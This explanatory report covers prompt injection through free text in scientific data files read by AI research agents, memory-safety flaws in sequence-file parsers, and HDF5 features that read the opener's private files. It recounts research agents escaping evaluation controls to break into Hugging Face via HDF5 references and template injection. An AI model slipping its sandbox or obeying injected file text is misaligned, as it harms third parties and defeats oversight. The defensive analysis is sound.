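# Instruction injection through scientific data files read by AI research agents

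## Scientific files, the programs that read them and the agents that use them

Instruction injection, or indirect prompt injection, means placing text in data so that a language model reading the data acts on the text as a command. Web pages and e-mails are the familiar carriers, but scientific data files can also carry such text because nearly every format has room for free prose beside the measurements. People were long the main readers of this prose, but research agents now read it too. These agents are language models that carry out research tasks by calling tools, for instance to search for data, run code and write reports. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists prompt injection and hostile retrieved content among eight technical limitations of research with such agents.

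A file can also do harm without containing instructions. It may trigger a flaw in the program that opens it, use an ordinary feature of its format to access resources that the reader is allowed to open but the sender is not, or contain a false description. These routes are easy to confuse because they all begin with a file from a stranger, but a defense against one is often useless against another. Following one dataset from its author to an agent's report shows where each one arises.

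### From the laboratory to the repository

Suppose a laboratory wants to publish data on which genes are active in several thousand single cells from a mouse. It can submit the data to the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a public repository of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Under NCBI's *Submitting high-throughput sequence data to GEO*, the submitter provides raw data, processed data and a metadata spreadsheet in which they describe the study, the samples and all the protocols. GEO passes the raw files to the Sequence Read Archive (SRA), which stores unprocessed sequencing output, and NCBI automatically creates linked records for the project and the samples. The study receives a stable accession number, typically within five business days, and the submitter can update the records at any time after that.

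The repository queues submissions for review, its curators may ask for further files, and NCBI deletes files that do not fit a supported format. It also asks for an MD5 checksum of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. A matching checksum is good evidence that the file arrived intact, but it does not show whether the submitter's description is true.

Such description is plentiful and untidy. Alnasir (2026), in *Reading Between the Reads*, counted 41,593,302 experiments in the SRA's metadata of September 2026, about 99 times as many as in December 2013. The field for library preparation, the laboratory steps that turn a sample into something a sequencer can read, was empty in 67.65% of them, though the information is often in another field. Alnasir searched that field and the general design description for terms belonging to three common preparation steps, and found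 all three in 1,197,367 experiments. A search of the library preparation field alone would have missed 50.6% of those. To find out how a laboratory prepared its samples, a person or an agent therefore has to read free text in more than one field.

### What the files hold

The mouse laboratory's raw data are in FASTQ, the usual format for a sequencer's output. Each read, a short stretch of DNA, has a header that identifies it, a line of bases, a separator, and a line of characters that encode the machine's confidence in each base (Ney, Koscher and colleagues, 2017, *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*). *Compression of FASTQ and SAM Format Sequencing Data* calls the header "an arbitrary text identifier". The format has no official standard, according to *fqtools*, a paper on a FASTQ software suite, and most tools fail on reads whose sequence runs over several lines.

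To find out which genes the reads come from, an analyst aligns them to a reference genome. The reference is usually in FASTA, an older and simpler format in which each sequence has one definition line followed by the letters of the sequence. In a submission to NCBI, the definition line holds an identifier, the organism and, optionally, a brief free-text description, which becomes the definition field of the public record.

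The alignment produces a SAM file. A BAM file holds the same information in compressed binary form, and a CRAM file saves further space by recording mainly how the reads differ from the reference. The SAM/BAM Format Specification Working Group's *Sequence Alignment/Map Format Specification* (2024) requires eleven fields for every alignment, most of them numbers or short codes. The optional header is less restrictive and has description fields, a field for the command line of each program that has processed the file, and comment lines.

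A study of genetic variation would go one step further and produce a VCF file, or its binary counterpart BCF, which lists positions in the genome and the variants the samples carry there. VCF files open with lines of meta-information, some free-form and some with descriptions in quotation marks. Our laboratory has gene counts instead, which GEO accepts in HDF5, a general container for large numerical arrays. An HDF5 file is organized like a tree of folders, and whoever creates it can attach named notes, called attributes, to any folder or array.

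File formats in other sciences also store free text alongside data. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) keeps the atomic structures of proteins as mmCIF files. In one field, documented in PDB's *Data Item _entity.details*, depositors can write several lines of ordinary prose about special features of a molecule, and about 7.8% of current entries use it. DICOM, the format used for hospital scans, stores the image with details of the patient, the machine and the examination, including free-text descriptions and comments.

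After the download, a program's parser reads each file and turns its bytes into usable data. The parser follows a grammar that fixes in advance which bytes are structure and which are content. In SAM files, for example, header lines begin with "@", and no read name may contain that character. The *Variant Call Format Specification* (2026) from samtools requires a numeric code for a semicolon within a value wherever a bare semicolon would separate two fields, and a backslash before a quotation mark inside a description. A correct parser therefore never turns a description into a data line, whatever the description contains.

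These rules protect only the parser, because they apply to the characters in a file and not to what the text means. A SAM comment line may contain anything after its opening tag, so a comment in plain English is valid whether it is useful, false or an instruction to a machine.

### How a file reaches a model

An agent works in a loop. The model requests a tool, an ordinary program around the model runs the tool, and that program adds the output to the model's context, which is all the text the model has available when it produces the next step. The loop continues until the model writes its report. With the mouse data, the early requests might fetch the repository record, list the downloaded files, print the README (the plain-text guide that often comes with a dataset) and show the column names of the count table. The counts are far too many for any context, so the model works mostly from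 summaries of them, but the descriptive text is short and tends to enter the context word for word.

How much of a file's text reaches the model depends on the tool. In an example from *Paper2Agent* (2025), a user gives an agent a single-cell file in .h5ad, a type of HDF5 file, and asks for standard quality control. The agent calls a ready-made function that draws on Scanpy, a package for single-cell analysis, and reports that the step is complete. Little text needs to pass through the model in this case. In *TCellAlign* (2026), by contrast, one prompt has a model read the full text of a paper and extract the title, the identifiers and any evidence of single-cell data, which ordinary code then checks against a database.

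In *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, Poon, Goneos and colleagues (2026) gave some models PDF files directly and had the same models, working as agents, open the PDFs with file, shell and document tools. On 20 sequencing protocols, they found no significant difference in how well the models reconstructed the finished DNA library. They also tested four text extraction programs. Three recovered all 80 test sequences exactly, and the fourth, which relied on optical character recognition, recovered 71. Scientists want accurate extraction, but it also makes these tools unlikely to drop unwanted text.

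Agents already handle public data in bulk. Arc Institute's *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025) describes scBaseCount, a collection for which AI agents curated and reprocessed public data from more than 200 million cells of 21 species. *GenoMAS* (2025), however, tested six agents, including Claude Code, on the kind of gene expression data that GEO holds and judged that all six lacked precise control over the procedure.

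The model's context has no grammar like the parser's. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of the README reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes as input. Developers put special markers between the parts and train models to give tool output less authority than the user. But the markers are also input, and the training produces a tendency of varying strength, not a guarantee like the VCF rule about quotation marks. The *TCellAlign* prompt illustrates this. It demands valid JSON, a strict notation for structured data, and asks the model to extract clues without deciding whether the paper qualifies. A program can check that the answer is valid JSON, but no program can check in the same way that the paper's sentences influenced the answer only as evidence and never as orders.

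Developers also can't solve the problem by having agents disregard every suggestion they come across, because acting on material it finds is a useful part of a research agent's job. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes tests in which agents had to retrieve sets of virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a public database. In one of 360 runs, the model GPT-5.5 found and used a specialized retrieval program that nobody had mentioned to it. That was the only run on that question to produce the right answer.

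### Four routes to harm

A trust boundary is the point at which content from an untrusted party enters a system that holds permissions. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) places the honest scientist and the AI research system on one side of this boundary, and the open repositories and the adversary on the other. The mouse dataset crosses the boundary when an agent downloads it. A hostile file's possible effects depend on what the system can access or use (private files, passwords, a network connection, a scientist's signature under a paper) and on how the file takes effect.

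A memory error is a flaw that lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. In a textbook case, a program reserves space for a sequence of a certain length, then copies in a longer one without checking. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, and the program may crash or, in the worst case, run code chosen by the attacker. Such an attack doesn't require a language model. Ney and colleagues carried one out using synthesized DNA, against a program they had deliberately weakened. Memory errors reported in published software usually receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and are fixed by correcting the program.

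Sometimes an attack uses a legitimate file feature rather than a bug in the program. HDF5, for example, lets a file point to a second file that holds part of its data, which is convenient for very large datasets. This becomes dangerous when an attacker chooses the second file and the program opens it with the permissions of whoever is running it. Whether a given case deserves a CVE is debatable, because the software did what its designers intended.

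Instruction injection requires a model that acts on text from the file as a command. The parser works correctly and delivers a text field, which then enters the model's context. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools, so an agent that can only write a summary can do less harm than one that can run code or send messages.

False metadata is untrue descriptive text that misleads an agent without telling it to do anything. An agent that believes a false sample description is making roughly the mistake a trusting postdoc would make. Gyevnár and colleagues' attack, which they call indirect data poisoning, relies partly on false metadata. They explicitly distinguish it from injection because the dataset needs no malicious instructions about how to process it. Their term covers more than false metadata, since they always combined misleading text, such as a README, with invented or altered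 data. Their results therefore do not show how much the text would achieve alone.

Of the four, only instruction injection is specific to language models. The memory error and the file feature threaten any laboratory that opens files from strangers, whether or not it uses AI, and false metadata can mislead a human reader too. In those cases, an agent mainly changes how many files get opened and how closely anyone looks at them.

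Two other attacks sound similar and fall outside all four definitions. In the poisoning of training data, an attacker plants material that a developer later uses to train a model. The effect then sits in the model itself and can appear in tasks where the planted file is nowhere in sight, whereas each of the four routes requires somebody to open the file during the task at hand. Gyevnár and colleagues rule training-data poisoning out by assumption: their agents run on sound models. (They do note that AI companies might one day scrape the poisoned dataset, in which case one file would serve both attacks.)

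The other related problem concerns biological models, which predict a molecule's properties from its sequence. Pope's 2026 simulation study, *Sleeper Code in Protein Data Files as Cyber Adversarial Vectors*, cites earlier work in which minor changes to a sequence shifted the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted. In such attacks, the attacker changes the data but not its description. The parser works properly and the file contains no injected instructions, so the error arises inside the predictive model.

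### Hard cases

A README might tell readers to use the second release of a dataset because the first contains errors. This is an instruction, and thousands of legitimate READMEs contain one like it. If the claim about the errors is true, there is no attack. If the claim is false and the agent switches versions because it believes it, the attack works through false metadata, even though the sentence is phrased as an instruction. It is instruction injection if the agent switches because the text told it to, whatever reason the text gave, if any.

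A tester can tell these apart by rewriting the sentence as a bare statement, "the first release contains errors", and running the agent again. If the agent still switches, the claim was enough to mislead it. If it doesn't, the agent had been following the command. For one of their five topics, Gyevnár and colleagues wrote a README that criticized the original dataset's methods and described invented improvements. By this test, the README belongs with false metadata, since it makes claims without telling the agent what to do.

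A header that misstates its author is harder to classify. SAM has a field for the sequencing center that produced a read, and a false name there is false metadata that makes the data seem more reputable than they are. Text in a file can also be falsely presented as a message to the model from the user or the agent's operator. That alone is still only a false description, but if the text includes a command and the agent carries it out, the case is instruction injection, and the false authorship is what gave the command its authority. The distinction matters in practice because checking a dataset's origin might expose a false sequencing center, but a dataset from a reputable source can still contain a command.

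Loading scripts, the short programs that often accompany a dataset to read it in, do not fit a single definition. Gyevnár and colleagues reasonably count them as metadata, because the scripts in their study were used to argue for a false conclusion. But a script is also code, and an agent that runs it does so with the user's permissions. The comments in a script can mislead like any other description. Harm from running it belongs with the legitimate features that use the reader's permissions, even though the agent, not a parser, started it. A single script can do both, in which case both routes should be recorded.

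### Counting successful attacks

Studies of these attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal, as the study defines it, was reached. The rate depends heavily on that definition. Gyevnár and colleagues sorted 450 runs into three grades. A run counted as no success if the agent did not find or use the poisoned dataset, as partial success if the agent analyzed the data but raised serious caveats or drew no firm conclusion, and as full success only if it endorsed the false conclusion without reservation. Agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56% of all runs, or about 59% of those in which the agent retrieved the dataset.

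Pope's definition of success is much weaker. A test succeeded if a harmless marker string survived at least one later stage of a simulated protein workflow, and this happened in nine of the ten conditions simulated. No stage treated a marker as a command, and the workflow used a simple stand-in instead of a working AI model. The finding is relevant because injected instructions must survive to have any effect, but the nine-in-ten figure should not be compared with the 49.56% because it does not measure how often an attack works.

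Ordinary errors also make successful attacks harder to count. Luebbert's agents faced no adversary, but Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences in three attempts at the same Ebola query, when the right answer was 266. A family tree built from one of the incomplete sets put the origin of the 2014 outbreak in 1922. An experimenter who only counted wrong conclusions after exposure to a hostile file would attribute some of these ordinary failures to the attacker. Gyevnár and colleagues address this problem well by making two versions of each poisoned dataset that push toward opposite conclusions. The two versions succeeded at statistically indistinguishable rates, and an agent's ordinary mistakes would be unlikely to match whichever direction the attacker chose.

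## Memory errors in programs that read sequence files

The classic memory error is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a buffer, the space set aside for data. If a buffer has room for eight bases of DNA and the program writes nine, the ninth overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which might be another variable or a record the program needs to manage its memory. Many widely used sequence readers are written in C or C++, where nothing prevents the ninth write unless a programmer has added a check.

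Buffer overflows are an easy mistake to make with sequence files because many of these files include the length of their data, which may appear as a number at the start of a record. If a parser reserves memory based on that number but copies until the data run out, it writes past the end of the buffer whenever the number is too small. The number is correct in ordinary files, so a program can run for years without anyone noticing that a check is missing.

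A fixed-size buffer can overflow even when every number in the file is accurate. Ney and colleagues point out that early high-throughput sequencers produced reads of 50 to 100 bases, while newer ones can produce reads of more than 60,000. A buffer with ample room for the older reads may be far too small for the newer ones.

Sometimes a program checks whether the data will fit but gets the arithmetic wrong. Computers usually store whole numbers in a fixed number of bytes, and a one-byte counter can hold only 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 brings it back to 0. Programmers call this an integer overflow. If it happens while a program is calculating how much space it needs, the total can be far too small, and data that are too large then appear to fit.

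The consequences of a buffer overflow depend on where the excess data land. The stack holds a function's working variables and the address where the program resumes when the function ends, so overwriting that address can redirect the program. The heap holds data that the program requests space for as it runs, and an attacker usually has to know more about its layout to gain control. A parser may also read past the end of a buffer, which can crash the program or disclose neighbouring memory but doesn't by itself let anyone run code.

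### Thirteen sequencing programs in 2017

In the paper that reported the DNA-encoded exploit, Ney and colleagues also surveyed ordinary sequencing software. They chose 13 open-source programs written in C or C++ from six stages of analysis. To make sure that biologists used the programs, they required each one to be available in Galaxy, a popular web platform for analysis, or to have been used in a major sequencing project, except for fqzcomp, which they had weakened for their exploit. As controls, they chose 10 internet-facing programs that have probably had to withstand attacks, such as the web server nginx and the remote login program OpenSSH.

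The researchers then counted the lines of code that call any of six C functions considered unsafe because they copy or assemble text without checking that it fits, or are easy to use that way. The sequencing programs averaged 2.005 such lines per 1,000 and the controls 0.185, an 11-fold difference. If the two groups were alike, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The researchers also expected more fixed-size buffers in the sequencing programs, but the rates were similar, at 6.729 and 7.312 per 1,000 lines.

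The programs behind the 11-fold figure varied widely. Adding up the counts for each program gives about 7.6 unsafe calls per 1,000 lines for PeakSeq, which looks for places where proteins bind to DNA, and about 4.4 for the aligner BWA. But seven of the 13 had a lower rate than the database PostgreSQL, which had the highest rate among the controls at about 0.85. The survey is therefore good evidence that some popular sequencing programs were carelessly written, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. An unsafe call is also not necessarily a flaw, since the programmer may have checked the length of the data a few lines earlier.

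However, Ney and colleagues quickly found real overflows in three of the 13 programs. They used a commercial code analyzer, read parts of the code themselves, and built files that crashed each of the three. SOAPdenovo2, which assembles genomes, copied reads into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they fit. The fastx-toolkit, which computes statistics on raw reads, checked their length, but against the wrong limit. A programmer had written "that's pretty arbitrary... should be enough for now" beside the buffer's size. The third program, samtools, wrote a new version of a file's header into the memory that held the original, which was safe only if the new header was no longer than the old one.

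Of these three flaws, only the one in samtools involved the functions that the survey counted, so a low count would have been weak evidence that a program was safe. The researchers did not try to build exploits from the crashes. When they told the developers, they learned that many had never considered the security of their software.

### The BWA flaw

BWA, the Burrows-Wheeler Aligner, matches reads to a reference genome and had the third-highest rate of unsafe calls in the 2017 survey. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-10269* (2019), versions before 23 January 2019 had a stack overflow in the code that reads one of the files accompanying the reference genome. An attacker could use it to crash the program "or possibly execute arbitrary code".

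Sandia National Laboratories' *Personalized medicine software vulnerability uncovered by Sandia researchers* explains how a hostile file might reach a hospital. BWA users downloaded the reference genome from government servers over an insecure connection, so an attacker on the network could intercept it and add hostile content. Researchers at Sandia and the University of Illinois simulated this with two servers, one supplying the standard genome and the other intercepting it. The attack changed the patient's genetic data during alignment. A doctor relying on such a result might prescribe a drug that was useless or toxic for that patient.

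The developers issued a patch. The user had requested a standard file from a reputable source, and the attack took place while the file was in transit. An agent that downloads only from official repositories would be exposed to the same kind of attack if its connection were insecure.

### HTSlib in 2026

Samtools, bcftools and many other programs use the C library HTSlib to read SAM, BAM, CRAM, VCF and BCF files, so a flaw in its parsers can affect any of them. Robert Davies of the SAMtools team disclosed nine such flaws on 18 March 2026 in *HTSlib <= 1.23 Multiple vulnerabilities in the CRAM file reader*.

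CRAM is hard to read safely because it saves space in many ways. It records differences from the reference, can encode numbers by several methods, and can leave out a read's sequence altogether. Each method needs its own decoding code, and most of the nine flaws came from checks in that code that were missing, incomplete, too late or off by one.

Three of the five high-severity flaws allowed a file to write a single byte past the end of a buffer, which may change a value that affects the program's later behaviour. For all five, Davies wrote: "It may be possible to use this to obtain arbitrary code execution." This is a judgment about the type of error, and the disclosure does not report that anyone had done it. One of the four moderate flaws typically crashes the program. The other three involve reading outside a buffer, which may cause a crash or leak information.

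Davies disclosed a tenth flaw the same day in *CVE-2026-31970* (2026). It is an overflow, also of high severity, in the code that reads an index, a small companion file that lets a program jump to one part of a large compressed file. Users who could not update at once could delete indexes from untrusted sources and rebuild them, whereas none of the nine CRAM flaws had a workaround. The SAMtools team also reported a moderate flaw in samtools itself that could cause it to read memory it had already released.

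Davies's *HTSlib <= 1.23.1 Multiple vulnerabilities in file reading code* (2026) reported seven more issues on 9 July. One was in the BCF reader, two were in the handling of FASTA and CRAM indexes, and four were in the CRAM decoder.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Part of HTSlib | Severity | Affected up to | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | CRAM reader | 5 high, 4 moderate | 1.23 | 1.23.1, 1.22.2, 1.21.1 |
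| 18 March | Index of compressed files | 1 high | 1.23 | 1.23.1, 1.22.2, 1.21.1 |
| 9 July | BCF reader, FASTA and CRAM indexes, CRAM decoder | 5 high, 2 moderate | 1.23.1 | 1.24, 1.23.2, 1.22.3, 1.21.2 |

A laboratory that updated promptly in March therefore had to update again in July. Davies repeated the sentence about code execution for three of the five high-severity issues. For the two index flaws, the disclosure describes writes outside the proper memory but includes no prediction about code execution.

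Two of the July issues affected only CRAM 4, an experimental version of the format that nobody was using yet. The team fixed them in older releases and then removed CRAM 4 from current and future ones. Deleting unused code is probably the easiest remedy, and it also removes any undiscovered flaws in that code.

### The same mistakes in other sciences

Programs that read other kinds of scientific files have memory errors too. The library libbiosig reads medical signals such as heart and brain recordings in many file formats, and several other scientific programs are built on it. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported several stack overflows in version 3.9.1, all in the reader for a single format. The overflows received six CVE numbers from 2025. The same announcement covered out-of-bounds reads, unpatched at the time, in a library for DICOM, the hospital scan format.

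Cisco Talos' *The Biosig Project libbiosig Nicolet WFT parsing heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (March 2026) reports another overflow, this time on the heap. The developers had released a patch three days after hearing about it. Talos also found that a compile-time protection, on by default on at least some platforms, detects this overflow and stops the program, so the worst outcome is a crash. A laboratory gets this benefit without changing the parser, but only if its copy was compiled with the protection on.

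Talos wrote that the earlier flaws could "possibly" lead to code execution and that the later one "can" do so. Such wording is a poor basis for ranking libraries, and the stronger verb does not necessarily mean that libbiosig's flaws are more dangerous than HTSlib's.

### From a flaw to an attack

A flaw is known once someone has identified the mistake, and often they can also use it to crash the program. A working exploit makes the program do something useful to an attacker. This is usually much harder, because modern systems place code and data at unpredictable addresses, prevent data from running as code and check for damage to the stack. Ney and colleagues switched off protections of this kind for their DNA exploit. An attack in use also requires someone who wants to harm a particular laboratory or its data and considers this the best way to do it.

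The public evidence for HTSlib and libbiosig consists mainly of known flaws. The evidence for BWA is closer to a working exploit, since the researchers demonstrated the effect of an attack in their simulated network. Parser flaws can almost certainly lead to working exploits when skilled people put in the effort. According to Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, the security company's researchers found ways to run code on major hosted services in 2026 through memory flaws in image parsers, using libraries bundled inside other software.

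There appears to be no public report of a real-world attack on a sequence-file reader. Sandia knew of none involving BWA, and CyberScoop likewise reported that there was no evidence of exploitation. For one of the March flaws in HTSlib, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE. But CISA recorded that assessment on the day the flaw was disclosed, about two and a half hours before Davies's message to the security mailing list, so it doesn't cover the months since.

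Attackers have exploited flaws in related software. In *Genetic Information Insecurity as State of the Art*, Schumacher, Sawaya and colleagues (2020) mention that a foreign state exploited flaws in dnaLIMS, a program for managing work in DNA laboratories. This shows an interest in such laboratories, but dnaLIMS isn't a program for reading sequence files. In *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*, Zorz (October 2026) reported active attacks on a flaw in Brotli, a general-purpose compression library. Brotli is a more attractive target than HTSlib because all kinds of software use it, including Node.js, which runs many web services.

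The lack of reported attacks is mildly reassuring at best, because attacks could go unnoticed. When a program crashes on a downloaded file, most scientists will blame a bad download and try again, and a successful exploit need not cause a crash. It would be reasonable to treat attacks through sequence files as possible but probably rare, without estimating their probability.

### How slowly patches arrive

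A patch protects only users who install it. Fedora (2026) shipped a corrected samtools to users of its Linux distribution ten days after the March disclosure. The openEuler distribution published its update, *OESA-2026-2757* (2026), on 24 June, more than three months after the disclosure.

Debian, another Linux distribution, has been slower. Its stable release still offered HTSlib 1.21 on 5 December 2026, according to Debian's *htslib*, although the SAMtools team had prepared corrected versions of that series in March and July. Even Debian's "unstable" branch, which receives new software first, did not get a fixed version until 21 September. An agent that installs HTSlib from the stable release's standard packages therefore gets a copy with known flaws, and the installation looks normal.

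Debian's *CVE-2026-31971* classifies one of the high-severity March flaws as a "Minor issue" in the stable release. Debian gives no reason, but a plausible one is that HTSlib doesn't accept incoming connections from the internet, so a person has to obtain a hostile file and open it. That reasoning makes sense for a scientist who works with files from their own sequencer, but much less for an agent that fetches hundreds of public datasets without anyone choosing them individually. CISA judged that an attacker could automate exploiting another of the March flaws.

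Updating the system's copy of HTSlib may not be enough either. According to the SAMtools download page, the source packages of samtools and bcftools each contain their own copy of the library, so someone who has built both programs from source may have two more copies to replace. Many laboratories also sensibly fix the software versions in an analysis for the length of a project so that early and late results remain comparable, but this leaves any flaws in those versions in place.

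Sequencing machines are updated on their own schedule. Schumacher and colleagues spent nine months interviewing people at 18 organizations and inspecting the equipment of several. They found that a visiting technician typically updates a sequencer's operating system and built-in software every 6 to 12 months. The laboratory is not allowed to modify the machine but is responsible for its security. Three of the four authors had founded a company that sells genetic data security, but their claim about update schedules is specific enough to check. In 2017, Ney and colleagues noted that BWA and samtools came installed on Illumina sequencers, so these file readers could also be updated infrequently.

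While a laboratory waits for an update, it can open unfamiliar files in a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked program can reach.

### Finding the flaws first

Ney and colleagues recommended that developers adopt ordinary security practices such as checking all input. Developers commonly find missing checks by fuzzing, in which a tool generates millions of altered files, feeds them to the parser and records any failures. Testers usually add instrumentation that stops the program at the first improper memory access, because a single byte written past a buffer often has no visible effect.

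Fuzzing has trouble with formats like CRAM. A random change to a compressed file often makes it invalid, so the parser rejects it before reaching the more complex code. Better tools make changes that follow the format's structure, but even a long run without a crash does not prove that a parser is sound. Four more flaws were reported in HTSlib's CRAM decoder less than four months after the release that fixed the first nine.

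AI models now help find memory errors in specialist scientific software. Davies thanked "Claude and Ada Logics" (Ada Logics is a security firm) for reporting bugs behind the stack overflow disclosed in July. Other credits went to the security firm Trail of Bits, together with Anthropic, for a heap overflow in CRAM 4, and to Team Atlanta, a group that builds automated bug finders, for the two moderate issues. Only the first credit names a model, so the list doesn't show how much of the work AI did in the other cases.

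Anthropic (2026) states that by 2 November its own program had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and that it knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. It also states that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2% as valid.

That success rate probably overstates how useful the findings are. It includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code can't normally be reached. Also, 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. VulnCheck, a security company, describes a maintainer who received five findings, only one of which was a real vulnerability. One maintainer's experience can't overturn a review of thousands of findings, but it does show that someone has to separate the real vulnerabilities from the rest.

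In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has since published details of some findings, but there are still far fewer patches than reports. Some lag is expected because patches take time to produce. Finding flaws no longer seems to be the slowest step, though. Anthropic says human review limits its reporting, and after a flaw is reported, a maintainer must write the fix, distributors must package it and laboratories must install it.

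The July flaws in HTSlib had no CVE numbers when Davies announced them, because GitHub, which assigns the project's numbers, had a long backlog. Many security scanners look for CVE numbers, so they may not flag an outdated copy until the numbers arrive. Meanwhile, the corrected code is public, and anyone can compare it with the old version to find the mistake. Finding flaws faster helps laboratories that update quickly, but it may leave the others worse off.

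### Memory-safe readers

A more thorough remedy is to write the parser in a language that checks every access to memory, such as Java or Rust. Trying to store a ninth base in a space for eight then causes an error instead of overwriting the neighbouring data. Existing sequence readers of this kind include htsjdk in Java and noodles in Rust. But Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked parts of the code, and those parts need the same scrutiny as C.

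Replacing HTSlib would take years because so many programs depend on its exact behaviour. Scientists also cannot tell from the language of an analysis script which language reads the file. For example, the popular Python package pysam reads files through HTSlib, which is written in C, so a script written entirely in Python can still run into a C memory error.

A memory-safe parser can also run out of memory if nobody sets a limit, as can a program in any language. One of the July flaws allowed a malformed index to make the program use more and more memory. Safer code would prevent the memory errors that have also affected programs that read HDF5 files, but it would not change what the HDF5 format permits, including links to other files.

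## File features that use the reader's permissions

HDF5's external raw storage feature lets a file keep its data in a second file. The first file holds a dataset's name, shape and number type, plus the location of the second file. When a program requests the dataset, the HDF5 library opens the second file and returns its bytes as numbers. Programs can therefore read many gigabytes of an instrument's raw output through a small HDF5 file without copying the data.

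Whoever writes the HDF5 file chooses the location from which the library reads data, but needs no access to that location because the library uses the reader's permissions. If the location is a private file on the reader's computer, the library returns that file's contents as though they were measurements. This involves no memory error, and the HDF5 file may conform fully to the specification. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses one party's authority to carry out another party's choice.

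To exploit this, the file's author also has to get the contents back. A scientist who opens such a file on a laptop sees their own data in an odd form, and the author learns nothing unless the scientist shares the result. A web service that displays the contents of uploaded files returns the data automatically. The risk for a research agent depends on whether it can publish or send what it reads.

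HDF5 has two similar features. An external link is a name in the file's folder tree that leads to an object in another HDF5 file, and a virtual dataset combines pieces of several HDF5 files into one array. Both can only target HDF5 files, whereas external raw storage can read any file as a run of numbers, so it puts more of a computer's private files at risk. DICOM's flexibility has caused a different problem. According to tmart234's *DICOM Security 102*, a researcher showed in 2019 that the format's undefined opening bytes allow one file to be both a valid scan and a working program.

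### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. They had been working as agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation.

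Heber (2026), executive director of the HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, writes that one of the agent's initial techniques was to upload HDF5 files that referred to data on the processing server. The files were valid, so Hugging Face's dataset service opened them, read the local files they referred to and returned the contents to the agent. *HDF5 Audit Report* (Heber and Pourmal, 2026) specifies that these included source files and the service process's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys.

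Hugging Face's two accounts of the break-in differ on one of the two ways in. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a malicious dataset that exploited two ways of running code on a processing server. One was a dataset loader that accepted remote code, and the other was a template injection, in which a service fills in a text template and ends up running part of the inserted text as code. The disclosure does not mention HDF5. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, also describes the template injection, but gives the other way in as HDF5 external storage, which had disclosed files without running any code.

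Hugging Face most likely corrected its description after further analysis. It published the first account within days of the intrusion, while it was still assessing the damage. Elastic, a security company, writes that both techniques targeted the same dataset loader, which might explain why the first account mentioned a loader. In any case, the HDF5 files were only part of the attack. In the first account, Hugging Face attributes the theft of cluster credentials and the spread to other systems to code execution, which the attacker gained through the template injection.

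In this case, language models were the attackers, and their target was ordinary software that opened uploaded files automatically. No model had to read or obey any text in those files. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that attackers can target a service through a data file, but it provides no evidence about whether agents follow instructions they find in data.

Hugging Face fixed the problem by changing how its own software handles external references, without an update to the HDF5 library. Heber and Pourmal did not test that fix.

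### The audit of August 2026

Heber and Pourmal's audit, published on 31 August, covers the HDF5 format and core library, the official command-line tools, plugins, a selection of applications, the software supply chain, independent implementations of the format and the readability of old archives. They worked mostly from public documents, source code and vulnerability records, and reproduced few of the problems themselves. They chose their cases deliberately instead of sampling them, so the audit shows what can go wrong but not how often.

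The audit's 14 findings each describe a specific scenario. Eight involve an attacker, five involve accidental damage or incompatible software, and one involves the disclosure of sensitive descriptions in a shared file. Heber and Pourmal rated one scenario critical, four high, four between moderate and high, and five moderate, but half of these ratings are provisional. They left four other observations unrated for lack of evidence. The HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file*, a summary of the audit, warns readers not to treat these numbers as a score for HDF5 or an estimate of how common the problems are.

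Five of the findings concern applications that let a file influence their behavior too much. Keras and TensorFlow appear in four of them. Both are widely used packages for building neural networks, and Keras can store models as HDF5 files.

| Software | What it did | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's dataset service | Followed references to outside data | Disclosed local files | Critical |
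| Keras, loading a model | Followed references to outside data | Disclosed local files | High |
| Keras, loading an older HDF5 model | Ran code stored in the model despite a "safe mode" setting | Code execution | High |
| TensorFlow 2.17.0 | Looked for HDF5 plugins in an unsecured location | A local attacker could gain higher privileges | High |
| Keras, loading model weights | Reserved memory for whatever array size the file declared | Ran out of memory | Moderate |

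The Hugging Face and Keras disclosures involved the same HDF5 feature, and Heber and Pourmal considered their impact equally serious. The Hugging Face case received the higher rating because its service followed the references during normal operation, which made an attack easy to repeat or automate. That rating applies only to the service as it was in July, not to the service today or to HDF5 as a whole. The disclosure through Keras received a CVE, but as a flaw in Keras rather than in HDF5.

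An attacker may need only a small file to cause the memory problem in Keras. HDF5 allows a file to declare an array far larger than the data stored for it, for instance when most of the array is empty. If the declared array is enormous, a program that reserves all the space at once will fail. The remedy is a limit in the application, since the declaration is valid.

### Unchecked sizes and offsets

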